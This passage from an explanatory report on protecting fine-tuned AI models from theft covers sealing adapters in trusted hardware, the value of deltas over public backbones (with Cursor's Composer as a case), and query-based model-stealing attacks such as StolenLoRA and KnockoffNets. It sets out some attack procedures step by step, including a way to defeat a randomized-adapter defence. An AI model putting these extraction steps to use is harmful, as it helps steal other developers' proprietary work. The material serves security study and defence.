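LoREnc clearly beat the older defence, but Ahn and colleagues' description of the repaired model as far below the original seems generous to it. With four patterns removed, the attacker regained 0.113 of the 0.149 points lost, or about three quarters, in one pass of training, and a thief could train for longer. Removing 64 patterns held the recovery to about 40%, but slowed the part of the model they timed on a smartphone by 28%, compared with 0.22% for four patterns.

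A second test used Spectral DeTuning, an attack that estimates the weights shared by many models built on the same backbone. The estimates stayed far from the original weights even as the number of adapters grew.

Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance to attacks like these, not cryptographic guarantees, and they exclude leaked keys and physical side channels. Key handling matters because the processor needs the keys for every answer. If the GPU multiplies by them, the device's owner may be able to read them. If the TEE does the multiplication, each answer is delayed by repeated crossings between it and the GPU, like those that slowed PKUS. The smartphone figures appear to cover only the extra arithmetic, not this delay.

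### Whose backbone it is

The argument for protecting the backbone doesn't apply when the backbone is already public, because a thief who takes LLaMA3-8B from a customer's phone gets only what anyone can download. CoreGuard and LoREnc were both tested on public models as stand-ins for private ones. That is a reasonable way to test a defense, but in practice nobody would need to break the defense to get those models. When a company ships a backbone that it trained itself and has never released, the argument applies fully, and TEESlice is the wrong tool.

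Some products fall between these cases and get little help from either approach. For example, a firm might take a public model and continue training all of it on a large private dataset. The delta is then as big as the model, so the firm can't seal it without a lot of overhead, and attackers can undo a shuffle by comparing the shuffled weights with the public model.

### Where the three views part

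With a public backbone, supporters of sealing and their critics agree on most of the engineering. They differ on questions that experiments can answer:

- How much of a customized model's value comes from the delta? The less it adds to the backbone, the stronger the case for protecting the backbone, if the backbone is private.
- How many answers does an attacker need to copy the delta's behaviour, and how detailed must they be? A query limit can help only if copying takes far more queries than an honest customer sends.
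- How close can an attacker get by tuning the same backbone on its own data?
- Can an attacker calculate the secret weights from what it is able to observe? If so, sealing fails even at its narrow goal.
- Does knowing the backbone help an attacker in other ways, such as finding inputs that fool the tuned model? If it does, publishing the backbone carries a cost even when the delta stays secret.

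## Where the value of a customized model lies

The case for sealing only the delta assumes that the delta is what a thief would want. Its small size is no argument against this, since a file of 35 megabytes can hold the result of a lot of expensive work. But people measure a delta's worth in at least four ways, which often disagree:

- how many points the tuned model scores above its backbone on the same test
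- how much of the total training compute went into the customization
- how much the training data cost to collect or create
- how much a rival would have to spend to get an equally useful model without the delta

Stealing an adapter saves a thief only what it would take to get an equivalent model another way. An adapter that cost a million dollars to train therefore isn't worth stealing if a free model does the same job, but one trained in an afternoon may be worth a great deal if nobody else has the training data.

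The gain in score is the easiest part of a customized model's value to measure, but it can be badly misleading. Vasani and colleagues tested Nova Micro, the smallest of their three Amazon models, on medical questions with four possible answers each. The untuned model got 0.03% right and the fully fine-tuned one 60.49%. Random guessing would get about 25%, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the untuned model's score. Most of its answers must have been in a form that the scoring didn't accept. The prompts did not specify a format, and Vasani and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts could have improved the untuned models substantially. A rival could therefore get an unknown share of the 60-point gain, perhaps most of it, by adding a sentence of instructions to the prompt.

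### Composer and its open backbone

Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI model can read files, change them and run commands. The company released its own model for this work, Composer 2, in March 2026 and a successor, Composer 2.5, in May. Both started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, anyone can download the weights for free and use them, even commercially, with attribution.

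Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that the connection came out within two days, after Kimi employees examined the model. A provider evidently can't count on keeping its choice of backbone secret.

Cursor's research team described the training in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). They first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in a close imitation of Cursor's product and was rewarded for good solutions. The table combines the report's scores with those Cursor gives for Composer 2.5 on its product page.

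| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | None |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

Composer 2 beat Kimi by 25.3 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its lead is smaller on the public tests and depends on whether Cursor or Moonshot ran Kimi. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where a model fixes reported problems in public software projects, Composer 2 leads by 8.6 points in Cursor's run but only 0.7 in Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it leads by 14.4 points in Cursor's run and 10.9 in Moonshot's.

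The discrepancy is most likely due to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Cursor ran Kimi in Cursor's harness, where Composer had trained but Kimi had not. Part of Composer's gain is therefore a better fit to one product, and someone who stole the weights without the harness would lose some of that gain. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* treats this fit as the main lesson of Composer 2.5. If that is right, some of the product's value lies outside the backbone and the delta.

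The large gain on CursorBench is hard to interpret for the same reason. Cursor wrote the test, chose the training tasks to match real use and ran the comparison. The test's tasks are bigger and vaguer than those in most public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median task description is only 390 characters long. Cursor argues that such tasks better represent what its customers do, which is plausible.

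Outside testing confirms that Composer 2.5 is a strong product. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on an index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each in its maker's own tool at a high reasoning setting. Composer's fast version cost $0.44 per task, while Opus cost $4.14. These results don't separate Cursor's contribution from Moonshot's.

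### Compute share is not value share

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor spent about three times the base model's compute on Composer 2 and about 5.7 times on Composer 2.5.

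Cursor's 85% share of the compute behind Composer 2.5 doesn't measure its share of the model's value, because the effect of compute on a model varies. The first three units came with gains of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14.4 on Terminal-Bench over Kimi's scores in Cursor's runs. Going to 5.7 units came with further gains of 6.1 and 7.6 points. These gains can't be credited to compute alone, because the methods changed too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new way of giving the model written feedback at the point where it made a mistake.

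A deeper problem is that the contributions of the backbone and the delta can't be separated. If Cursor removed Composer 2's delta, the CursorBench score would fall from 61.3 to 36.0, a loss of 25.3 points. If it removed the backbone, the delta would have nothing to modify, and the score would presumably fall to zero, a loss of all 61.3 points. The two losses add up to more than the whole score, so no percentage split between the two parts can be right.

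The backbone's quality also affects the results of later training. Cursor's team continued pretraining a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder, for three different lengths of time, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards.

The backbone is indispensable, but a thief has no reason to steal one when several good ones are available for free. Cursor considered the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 as well as Kimi, and its team judged that all three performed quite well. Kimi answered 83.2% of a set of coding questions correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%, but DeepSeek did best on the other two measures.

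### What a rival would pay

How much a rival loses by not having Composer's delta depends on what else it can get. Moonshot has since released Kimi K2.6, another open model with the same architecture as K2.5. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page, Moonshot reports scores of 76.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 66.7 on Terminal-Bench. Both are higher than Composer 2's scores, and Composer 2.5 scores only 3.1 and 2.6 points higher than K2.6.

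These scores come from different harnesses, and K2.6 might do worse in Cursor's, as K2.5 did. Even so, a rival who only wants a good coding model can now download one that roughly matches Composer 2 on public tests. This makes Composer 2's delta worth much less to a thief, even though its gain over K2.5 and the compute that went into it haven't changed.

A rival who wants a model that works well in a product like Cursor's has a harder job. Cursor hasn't disclosed its training data, but it has described how it makes some of the training tasks. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, and the model being trained must rebuild the feature so that the tests pass. To run such tasks, each of Cursor's computing clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated development environments and start more than 500 per second. A thief with the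 finished weights would skip all of that work, which is a good reason to protect them.

A stolen copy would also become outdated quickly. Cursor describes training Composer on real user interactions and releasing improved versions several times a day. A thief who copies one version doesn't get the users whose feedback produces the next one.

In April 2026 SpaceX announced plans to buy Cursor for $60 billion. That price covers the editor, the staff and the customers as well as the model, so we can't work out the delta's value from it.

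Opinion also differs on what a private backbone is worth. The Decoder asked how valuable the big laboratories' own base models can be if a small team gets similar results by tuning a free one. Its article *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported that Cursor was training its next model from scratch rather than building on an open base, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier models. Cursor may want independence as much as quality. If it ever puts such a model on customers' machines, the risk of backbone theft raised in CoreGuard will fully apply.

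### When the delta is as large as the model

Composer is also an example of a model whose delta is hard to seal, because Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all of the public model's weights, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Cursor also trained new layers from scratch that predict several tokens ahead to make the model faster. In the worst case, then, the delta contains more than a trillion numbers.

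A tuned weight matrix can be written as W = W₀ + Δ, with the public W₀ on the GPU and the secret Δ in the TEE. If Δ has no simple structure, the TEE needs as many multiplications to compute Δx as it would to compute Wx, so having the GPU compute W₀x saves the TEE no work.

A low-rank delta avoids this. For a d by k matrix, a rank-r adapter needs r(d + k) multiplications, so it saves work only if

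r < dk/(d + k).

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 512 needs 25% of the full matrix's multiplications, and an adapter of rank 2,048 needs as many as the full matrix.

Cursor does not report the rank of Composer's changes. Since it offers the model only through its own products, outsiders can't subtract Kimi's weights to calculate the rank. The size of Cursor's weight updates could suggest a small delta. According to the report, Cursor sends the changes in the weights to the computers that run the model after every step of reinforcement learning, and these changes compress to a handful of gigabytes. The full model would take about 1,040 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

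But those gigabytes cover only a single step. The whole delta includes every step, plus the continued pretraining that came before them. Data can also compress well without having low rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else has only 4,096 non-zero entries, so a file listing them would be tiny. But the matrix's rank is 4,096, the highest possible, so no LoRA adapter of lower rank could reproduce it exactly. Small updates from step to step are therefore weak evidence that an adapter could hold everything Composer learned.

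The Nova models give a better idea of what full fine-tuning does to the weights. Vasani and colleagues found that rank-32 adapters kept 35% to 44% of the squared size of the weight change, and even rank-512 adapters kept only 68% to 78%. The changes were therefore spread over many directions. However, the compressed models often performed about as well as the full ones, and sometimes better, so much of the discarded change was apparently unnecessary for these tests. On questions about financial documents, for example, Nova Lite's exact-match score rose from about 49% to 55.6% after compression to rank 512.

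Developers might therefore be able to fine-tune the whole model, compress the delta and seal only the compressed version. It is unknown whether this would work for a model like Composer. Vasani and colleagues used moderate-sized sets of examples with known answers and leave larger tasks and reinforcement learning to future work.

Composer's secrecy depends mostly on keeping its weights on servers, where customers have no access to them. This doesn't hide the weights from the companies that host the model. Cursor's partner Fireworks AI ran the model during reinforcement learning, and its clusters rebuilt the weights from the chain of changes that Cursor sent. A firm that didn't trust its host would have to run the whole model inside GPUs that have their own TEE. At half a byte per weight, 1.04 trillion weights fill 520 gigabytes, so holding them would take at least seven 80-gigabyte H100s,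 which is feasible on a server but not on a customer's phone or laptop.

### How much tuning adds to what the backbone learned

Many customizations are much lighter than Composer's, and there is an old argument that such light tuning adds rather little. In a strong version, which researchers named the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in 2023, a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning it to be a helpful assistant mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, the value of a lightly tuned model lies mostly in its backbone, and a rival needs only a few good examples to replace the rest.

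The untuned Nova models fit this hypothesis, since their near-zero scores were due in large part to format. So does the theft of the BERT question-answering model, where jumbled questions were enough to bring out the same ability in a second copy of BERT. But the hypothesis was about general assistants, and we can infer little from it about a delta trained on facts or skills that the backbone never had.

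Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is another way to see how much the delta has to add for a given task. If a small adapter does as well as retraining every weight, the task probably didn't require much new learning. Vasani and colleagues made this comparison using rank-32 adapters trained with LoRA+, a variant that gives the adapter's B matrix a higher learning rate than its A matrix. On medical questions, LoRA+ tied with full fine-tuning for Nova Micro, scored 3.9 points lower for Nova Lite and scored 1.7 points higher for Nova Pro. On questions about medical images, it scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning for both models tested.

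On the more demanding financial questions, LoRA+ did worse than full fine-tuning on all three models, and its exact-match score on Nova Pro was 8.5 points lower. Rank seems to have been the limiting factor on that model, because compressing the fully tuned delta to rank 32 lowered the score by nearly as much, while compressing it to rank 512 lowered it by only 1.5 points. A small adapter can learn most of a task and still be less precise than a paying customer wants.

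Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Cursor's team cites several papers, including *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for the view that this training mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find. One way to check is to compare the average score with the best-of-K score, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. If training only shifts the model towards solutions it could already find, the average should rise and best-of-K should stay roughly flat.

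Both rose during Composer 2's training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this to suggest that the model was learning new solutions. That is reasonable evidence, but a solution can look new merely because it used to be rare. A model that solves a task on 0.5% of attempts has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If training raises the success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 97%, although the model could already find the solution. The curves also begin after Cursor's continued pretraining, so they don't show what the original Kimi could have done with many attempts.

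This dispute matters less to a thief than it might seem. A coding tool that succeeds on one attempt in five is far more useful than one that succeeds on one in 200, even if both can produce the same solutions. Making a hidden ability reliable can be expensive, so a delta that does this has some value.

### Different kinds of customization

The case for protecting a delta is weakest when it only teaches a format or a tone. Such deltas can produce the largest gains in score, as with Nova, but a rival can often match them with a better prompt or a small set of examples. Sealing one takes few resources but doesn't protect much, unless the style is itself the product, as with an adapter that draws one artist's characters.

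Training compute and public test scores can understate the value of a model tuned on private facts. Suppose a hospital group tunes a model on its internal treatment guidelines. The training may take little compute and produce no gain on public tests, but rivals can't buy the guidelines. Sealing the delta then protects confidentiality as well as commercial value, since tuned weights can reveal what was in the training data. It can't keep the facts from customers, though, because the model is meant to answer questions about them. The group could instead keep the guidelines in a database that the model consults, but then the database would need more protection than the delta.

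Sealing the delta works best technically for a narrow classifier, such as one that sorts X-rays into ten categories. The delta is small, and nearly all its value comes from labelled examples that someone paid experts to produce. But every answer the model gives is another label, so a rival with its own X-rays could use those answers to train a similar classifier. To that rival, the delta is worth no more than the cost of the queries needed to do so.

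A skill trained by reinforcement learning is often the most expensive to replace, because a rival needs the practice tasks, the infrastructure to run them and the compute. Its delta might be small enough to seal separately, because the reward for each attempt is often little more than pass or fail, which gives the model little to store. Composer isn't a clean test of this, because its delta also includes the effects of continued pretraining on a large amount of code. An owner can find out by compressing their own model's delta to a low rank and testing whether the skill survives. If it does, the owner can seal the small version and leave the backbone public; otherwise, the owner has to protect the whole model.

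## Copying a tuned image classifier through queries

An attacker who has the public backbone but not the delta can still send inputs to the finished model. To copy an image classifier this way, the attacker chooses some images, submits them to the victim and records the answers. The attacker then attaches a new adapter and task head to a downloaded backbone and trains them until the copy gives similar answers. If F is the victim and F′ the copy, the attacker looks for the adapter weights that minimize

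the average of D(F(x), F′(x)) over the images x,

where D measures how far apart two answers are.

The method is older than LoRA. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that the query images need not relate to the victim model's task. Their attacker knew nothing about the model's training data or internals, or even what its answer categories meant. It sent random photographs and trained a copy on the probabilities the model returned, and the copy performed well. They also report that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

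Random photographs work for copying a classifier because its probabilities carry more information than its top label alone. A bird classifier shown a picture of a kettle still spreads its probability over 200 species, and the spread depends on the shapes and colours it uses to tell birds apart.

Orekondy and colleagues found that the copy could have a different architecture from the victim. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* re-examined the attack the same year, with an attacker who starts from public pretrained networks. According to a later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked across architectures as long as the victim and the copy both used pretrained architectures. A customized model on a public backbone meets that condition by design.

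### How StolenLoRA chooses its queries

StolenLoRA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, uses something that Orekondy and colleagues' attacker did without: the names of the categories. A service usually has to tell its customers what its answers mean, so this is a mild assumption. It lets the attacker make pictures that suit the task:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes several picture descriptions for each category. A template asks for the subject, background, angle or pose, lighting and style, so that the pictures vary.
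2. A public image generator, SDXL-Turbo, turns each description into one picture.
3. The attacker makes ten pictures per category, labels them with the names used in their descriptions, and trains a first copy on them. This takes no queries.
4. The attacker makes a new batch, 1.5 times as large as the number of queries planned for the round, and runs the copy on it. If the copy predicts the intended category with at least 95% confidence, the attacker accepts that label without asking the victim.
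5. From the remaining pictures, the attacker sends the victim those on which the copy is least confident.
6. The attacker trains the copy on both groups and returns to step 4 until the queries run out.

Some of the free labels will be wrong because an image generator can draw the wrong species. During training, the attacker therefore replaces each label q with μq + (1 − μ)p, where p is the copy's own prediction and μ is a constant between 0 and 1. A label that conflicts with everything else the copy has learned gradually loses its influence.

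Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which sends every picture to the victim and trains on the answers.

The attack works with easily available tools. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the simple version's accuracy on one task fell only from 82.38% to 81.04%. Without a language model, it fell to 74.70%.

### What the copies scored

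The victims were five versions of ViT-Base, a vision transformer, each with a rank-4 LoRA adapter for a different task. The copies also used rank-4 adapters, and every attack had 10,000 queries. The copy started from the victim's own backbone in the identical-backbone setting and from a ViT-Base with different pretraining in the cross-backbone setting. In both settings, the victim returned its full probabilities.

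The table gives accuracy on each task's real test images. KnockoffNets is the older method that uses random photographs, and the StolenLoRA columns give whichever of its two versions did better.

| Task | Victim | KnockoffNets, identical backbone | StolenLoRA, identical backbone | KnockoffNets, cross-backbone | StolenLoRA, cross-backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 (bird species) | 88.09% | 70.95% | 75.35% | 6.77% | 50.14% |
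| Caltech256 (objects) | 94.47% | 85.69% | 89.30% | 41.34% | 65.01% |
| Indoor67 (indoor scenes) | 85.52% | 79.18% | 82.61% | 41.79% | 65.07% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 91.07% | 82.53% | 80.57% | 14.47% | 44.53% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 98.66% | 76.24% | 93.74% | 14.16% | 61.16% |

Wang and colleagues define attack success as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. When both models used the same backbone, attack success reached 96.60% on Indoor67. The abstract can be read as claiming this figure for attacks across different backbones too, but the highest result for those was 76.09%, also on Indoor67.

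Attack success measures how useful a copy is but gives little information about how often it agrees with the victim. On Indoor67, the victim was wrong on 14.48% of the images and the best copy on 17.39%, so the two could have disagreed on anywhere from 2.91% to 31.87% of the images.

A separate test suggests that even a very good copy matches its victim mainly on the task itself. Wang and colleagues trained a cross-backbone copy on the victim's own training data, then compared the two models' predictions. The predictions differed more on general web photographs than on the task's test images. The copy was far from functionally equivalent to the victim, though few customers would send a bird classifier images of anything else.

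Wang and colleagues also tested DFME, an attack that trains its own image generator from scratch and needs no real pictures. It scored 0.56% on the bird task, where guessing would score 0.5%. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that attacks of this kind need millions of queries instead of thousands. StolenLoRA doesn't need that many because its image generator can already produce roughly accurate images of birds such as sparrows.

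### What the known backbone contributes

The effect of the backbone is clearest with KnockoffNets. With the same number of queries, it scored 70.95% on the bird task when it started from the victim's backbone and 6.77% when it started from the other one. Over all five tasks, changing the backbone lowered the score of KnockoffNets by an average of 55 points and that of the selective version of StolenLoRA by 25.

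Better images help the attacker much less when the attacker has the victim's backbone. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between each attack's images and the victim's training data, where a lower score means a closer resemblance. On the bird task, StolenLoRA's images scored 2.14 and KnockoffNets' scored 51.44. Yet the simple version of StolenLoRA beat KnockoffNets by only 4.4 points with the identical backbone, compared with 39 points when the backbones differed. KnockoffNets did better on Food101. Flowers102 was the exception, where StolenLoRA led by 17.5 points.

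The benefit of choosing queries carefully also depended on the backbone. When the copy and victim had different backbones, the selective version of StolenLoRA beat the simple one on all five tasks, by up to 13 points. When they had the same backbone, it gained less than two points on three tasks and did worse on the other two. The labels it assigns without querying the victim may do more harm than good when the copy can already learn quickly from the victim's answers.

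The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding which backbone a firm used, so it doesn't show that hiding it protects the model. The victim's backbone was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories. The other backbone was trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k, without labels, by filling in hidden parts of photographs. It may have been a worse starting point for a small adapter, whichever model was being copied.

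Tuning the other backbone on the real training images and measuring its accuracy would be a useful control. A score of 88% on birds would mean that most of the gap comes from the mismatch with the victim, while 60% would mean that most of it comes from the backbone's weakness. Wang and colleagues trained such a model for their comparison of predictions, but they report its divergence from the victim and not its accuracy.

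Other evidence makes a large penalty for mismatched backbones less likely. When Krishna and colleagues copied a BERT model, they got slightly better results starting from the stronger XLNet than from BERT. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's backbone can also try several good ones and keep the copy that agrees best with the victim's answers, without sending more queries.

### Gecko's test of the public parts

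Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Gecko* whether the public part of a model helps someone copy the private part. In their system, the customer runs a public image network and the server applies a small private predictor to the resulting features, which stay encrypted.

The attacker sent ordinary ImageNet photographs to a model that sorts pictures into 101 object categories, and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. Gecko classified 95.48% of test images correctly, compared with 94.54% for an ordinary model tuned from the same backbone.

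| Victim | What the attacker did with the public parts | Copy's accuracy after 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuned model | Started from the same backbone and retrained everything | 93.11% |
| Gecko | Started from the same backbone and retrained everything | 85.71% |
| Gecko | Froze the backbone and trained the rest | 83.38% |
| Gecko | Froze the backbone and the public step that compresses its features | 55.81% |

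Reusing Gecko's public parts unchanged gave the attacker no advantage over retraining them. But the attacker who retrained everything also started from the same pretrained backbone, so the table doesn't show how well the attack would work without it.

Another test by Wei and colleagues addresses that question more directly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories such as ships and dogs, they let the attacker use a different backbone, then the victim's backbone, then the victim's backbone and the same compression. Accuracy did not consistently rise. This is evidence against a large benefit from knowing the exact backbone, at least on an easy task. Telling 200 bird species apart may depend more on the particular features a backbone has learned.

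The copy of Gecko scored lower than the copy of the ordinary model, but this is weaker evidence of protection than it looks. Each copy had to use the same type of predictor as its victim, and Gecko's takes 104,000 features drawn from every depth of the backbone. With 101 categories, Gecko's copy had to learn about 10.5 million weights from 6,400 answers. A real attacker could instead train a copy with the ordinary model's design on Gecko's answers. Those answers are slightly more accurate than the ordinary model's, so there is no obvious reason for such a copy to score much below 93%. Wei and colleagues describe the 85.71% as a substantial risk and claim only that Gecko doesn't add to it.

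When Wei and colleagues hid only some of the neurons in the first two layers of a privately trained network and exposed the rest, the copy gained 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries. This result supports TEESlice's approach of splitting a model before training it.

Wei and colleagues also tested the simplest kind of delta, a private predictor that sits on the backbone's final features. Copies of this predictor scored 19 to 27 points higher than copies of Gecko for attacks using 200 to 5,000 queries. The backbone has already discarded most of what is irrelevant to recognizing objects, so the attacker has an easier mapping to learn. A LoRA adapter inside the network, which they did not test, should avoid this weakness because the final features would then depend on secret weights too.

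### Returning only the label

A provider can return only the predicted class, without the probabilities. On the bird task, when the copy used the same backbone as the victim, this lowered the copy's accuracy under the simple version of StolenLoRA from 75.35% to 67.00%, which was still 76% of the victim's accuracy.

The effect was inconsistent across backbones. On Caltech256, the copy improved from 51.75% to 56.69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that bare labels may have kept the copy from fitting the synthetic pictures too closely.

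The label-only result also shows that an attacker needs to know little about the secret weights. One label out of 200 carries at most 7.6 bits of information, so 10,000 labels carry at most about 76,000 bits. A rank-4 adapter for a single 768 by 768 matrix, the size typical of ViT-Base, has 6,144 numbers, which take up about 98,000 bits when stored at 16 bits each, and the model has many such matrices. The labels hold too little information to specify the weights, but an attacker can still use them to train a backbone that already extracts useful image features to recognize the right 200 categories.

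### Sixty queries or ten thousand

The number of queries allowed may explain why these copies were useful while stolen copies in the TEESlice results were nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacker to fewer queries than 1% of the number of training images. For CUBS200, which has roughly 6,000 training images, that limit would be 60 queries, too few to cover even a third of the 200 species. StolenLoRA used 10,000 queries, which is 167 times that limit and more than the number of images the owner trained on.

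| Test | Queries | Queries per category | Victim returned | Copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice with ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Under 500 | Under 5 | Labels | 14% |
| StolenLoRA, CUBS200 | 10,000 | 50 | Labels | 76% |
| StolenLoRA, CUBS200 | 10,000 | 50 | Probabilities | 86% |
| Gecko, Caltech101 | 6,400 | 63 | Probabilities | 90% |

The number of queries is the most likely reason for most of the gap, though the tests differ in other ways, including the task and the network. Zhang and colleagues attacked with the published KnockoffNets code, and the same method scored 70.95% on birds with 10,000 queries and the victim's backbone.

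They also checked whether the attacker needs to know how the private slices fit onto the backbone. An attacker who knew only the backbone made copies that averaged 31.2% across their twelve main tests, compared with 29.1% for one who also knew the slices' layout, so hiding the layout would not have helped the owner.

Both sets of results can be right, because TEESlice only limits attackers to black-box access. A sealed delta is hard to copy with 60 labels, but an attacker with the right backbone and 10,000 labels can largely copy it.

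A limit of 60 queries is unrealistic for a real-time service on a device. At 30 images a second, an honest user would exceed it in just over two seconds, and an attacker would collect 10,000 answers in under six minutes. Any limit high enough for an afternoon's use of a camera app would also allow the attack.

A query limit makes more sense on a server that handles a specialized task and receives few queries. A clinic that sends 40 X-rays a day takes 250 days to reach 10,000, so a provider would have a good chance of noticing a customer who sends that many in a week. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. It might also need fewer than 10,000, since the selective version of StolenLoRA improved quickly with an identical backbone, and Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of queries that would work.

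### Answering from two adapters at random

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the number of queries alone and makes the answers harder to learn from. The owner trains two adapters, A and B, for the same task and minimizes

L(A) + L(B) − λ · KL(A‖B).

L is each adapter's error on the task. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two adapters' probabilities differ, and λ sets how much weight training gives to increasing that difference. The provider answers each query with one of the two adapters, picked at random, so the attacker has to learn from a mixture of somewhat inconsistent answers.

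On the bird task, this worked very well against KnockoffNets, whose copy on an identical backbone fell from 70.90% to 20.78%. It worked less well against StolenLoRA, where Wang and colleagues report drops of 22.95% for its simple version and 9.63% for its selective version. If these are percentage points, the selective copy still scored about 64%.

The difference probably arises because the adapters must stay accurate. If two adapters each label 88% of bird pictures correctly, they must agree on at least 76% of them. A photograph of a kettle has no right answer, so the adapters can disagree on it without making the owner's classifier less accurate. KnockoffNets relies on photographs like that. StolenLoRA sends pictures of birds, and its selective version also takes many of its labels from the picture descriptions, which the defence can't alter.

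The same constraint should make the defence weaker when the provider returns only labels, because two accurate adapters can then differ much less. Making them differ more reduces accuracy somewhat, and a customer who submits the same picture twice may get two different answers.

An attacker can exploit that inconsistency. Sending the same picture five times gives a 94% chance of getting answers from both adapters, and the attacker can then train the copy on the average of those answers. This takes more queries, so it is harder under a strict query limit, but it removes much of the inconsistency that the defence depends on. The provider could use a secret function of the image to choose the adapter, so that repeats always get the same answer, but the attacker could then change a few pixels each time. Wang and colleagues call their defence preliminary, and they tested it only against attacks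 that were not designed to get around it.

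## Copying a tuned language model from its text

A thief can learn more from a language model's replies than from an image classifier's labels. The bird classifier's labels carried at most 7.6 bits each. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could in principle reveal 15.6 bits with each token, or about 3,100 bits in a 200-token reply. The real amount is much lower, because most words are easy to predict from the words before them. But a reply can also contain things a label can't, such as the steps of a calculation or the wording of a contract clause.

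Language models are also harder to copy completely. An attacker can cover the bird classifier's one job with a few dozen pictures of each species, but can't list everything a customer might ask a language model. On prompts unlike those the attacker used, the copy mostly does what its own backbone would have done. It may also sound like the victim without having its knowledge, and readers may not notice.

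### Training on text or on probabilities

The simplest attack treats the victim's replies as ordinary training examples. The attacker sends a prompt x, receives a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and trains the copy S to minimize

−Σₙ log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

averaged over all the replies. Here p_S is the probability that the copy gives to the victim's next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far.

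If the service also returns the victim's own probabilities, p_T, the attacker can train the copy to match them at every position:

Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)].

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. With unlimited data, both methods have the same target, a copy whose probabilities equal the victim's, but with limited data the copy learns more from probabilities than from replies. Suppose the victim assigns 60% to "Tuesday" and 40% to "Wednesday". A single reply contains only one of these words, while the probabilities show both words and how likely each was.

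Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used a variant in which the copy writes the text and the victim scores it, so training corrects mistakes the copy itself makes. A service that returns probabilities only for its own replies doesn't directly allow this, but an attacker could send it the copy's text piece by piece and request one token each time.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked 14 language model providers. Thirteen documented an option to return probabilities, and eight actually returned them.

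### What imitation achieved in 2023

The best-known test of copying a model from its text alone had a discouraging result for thieves. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on nearly 90,000 conversations and answers from ChatGPT. The copies seemed excellent at first. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, paid raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

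Tests with checkable answers contradicted the raters' judgments. On general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the copies did no better than the untuned models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the copy's was entirely wrong, which raters without the relevant expertise could easily have missed.

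Copying a narrow ability worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues began with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. A copy trained on these improved greatly on that kind of question and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

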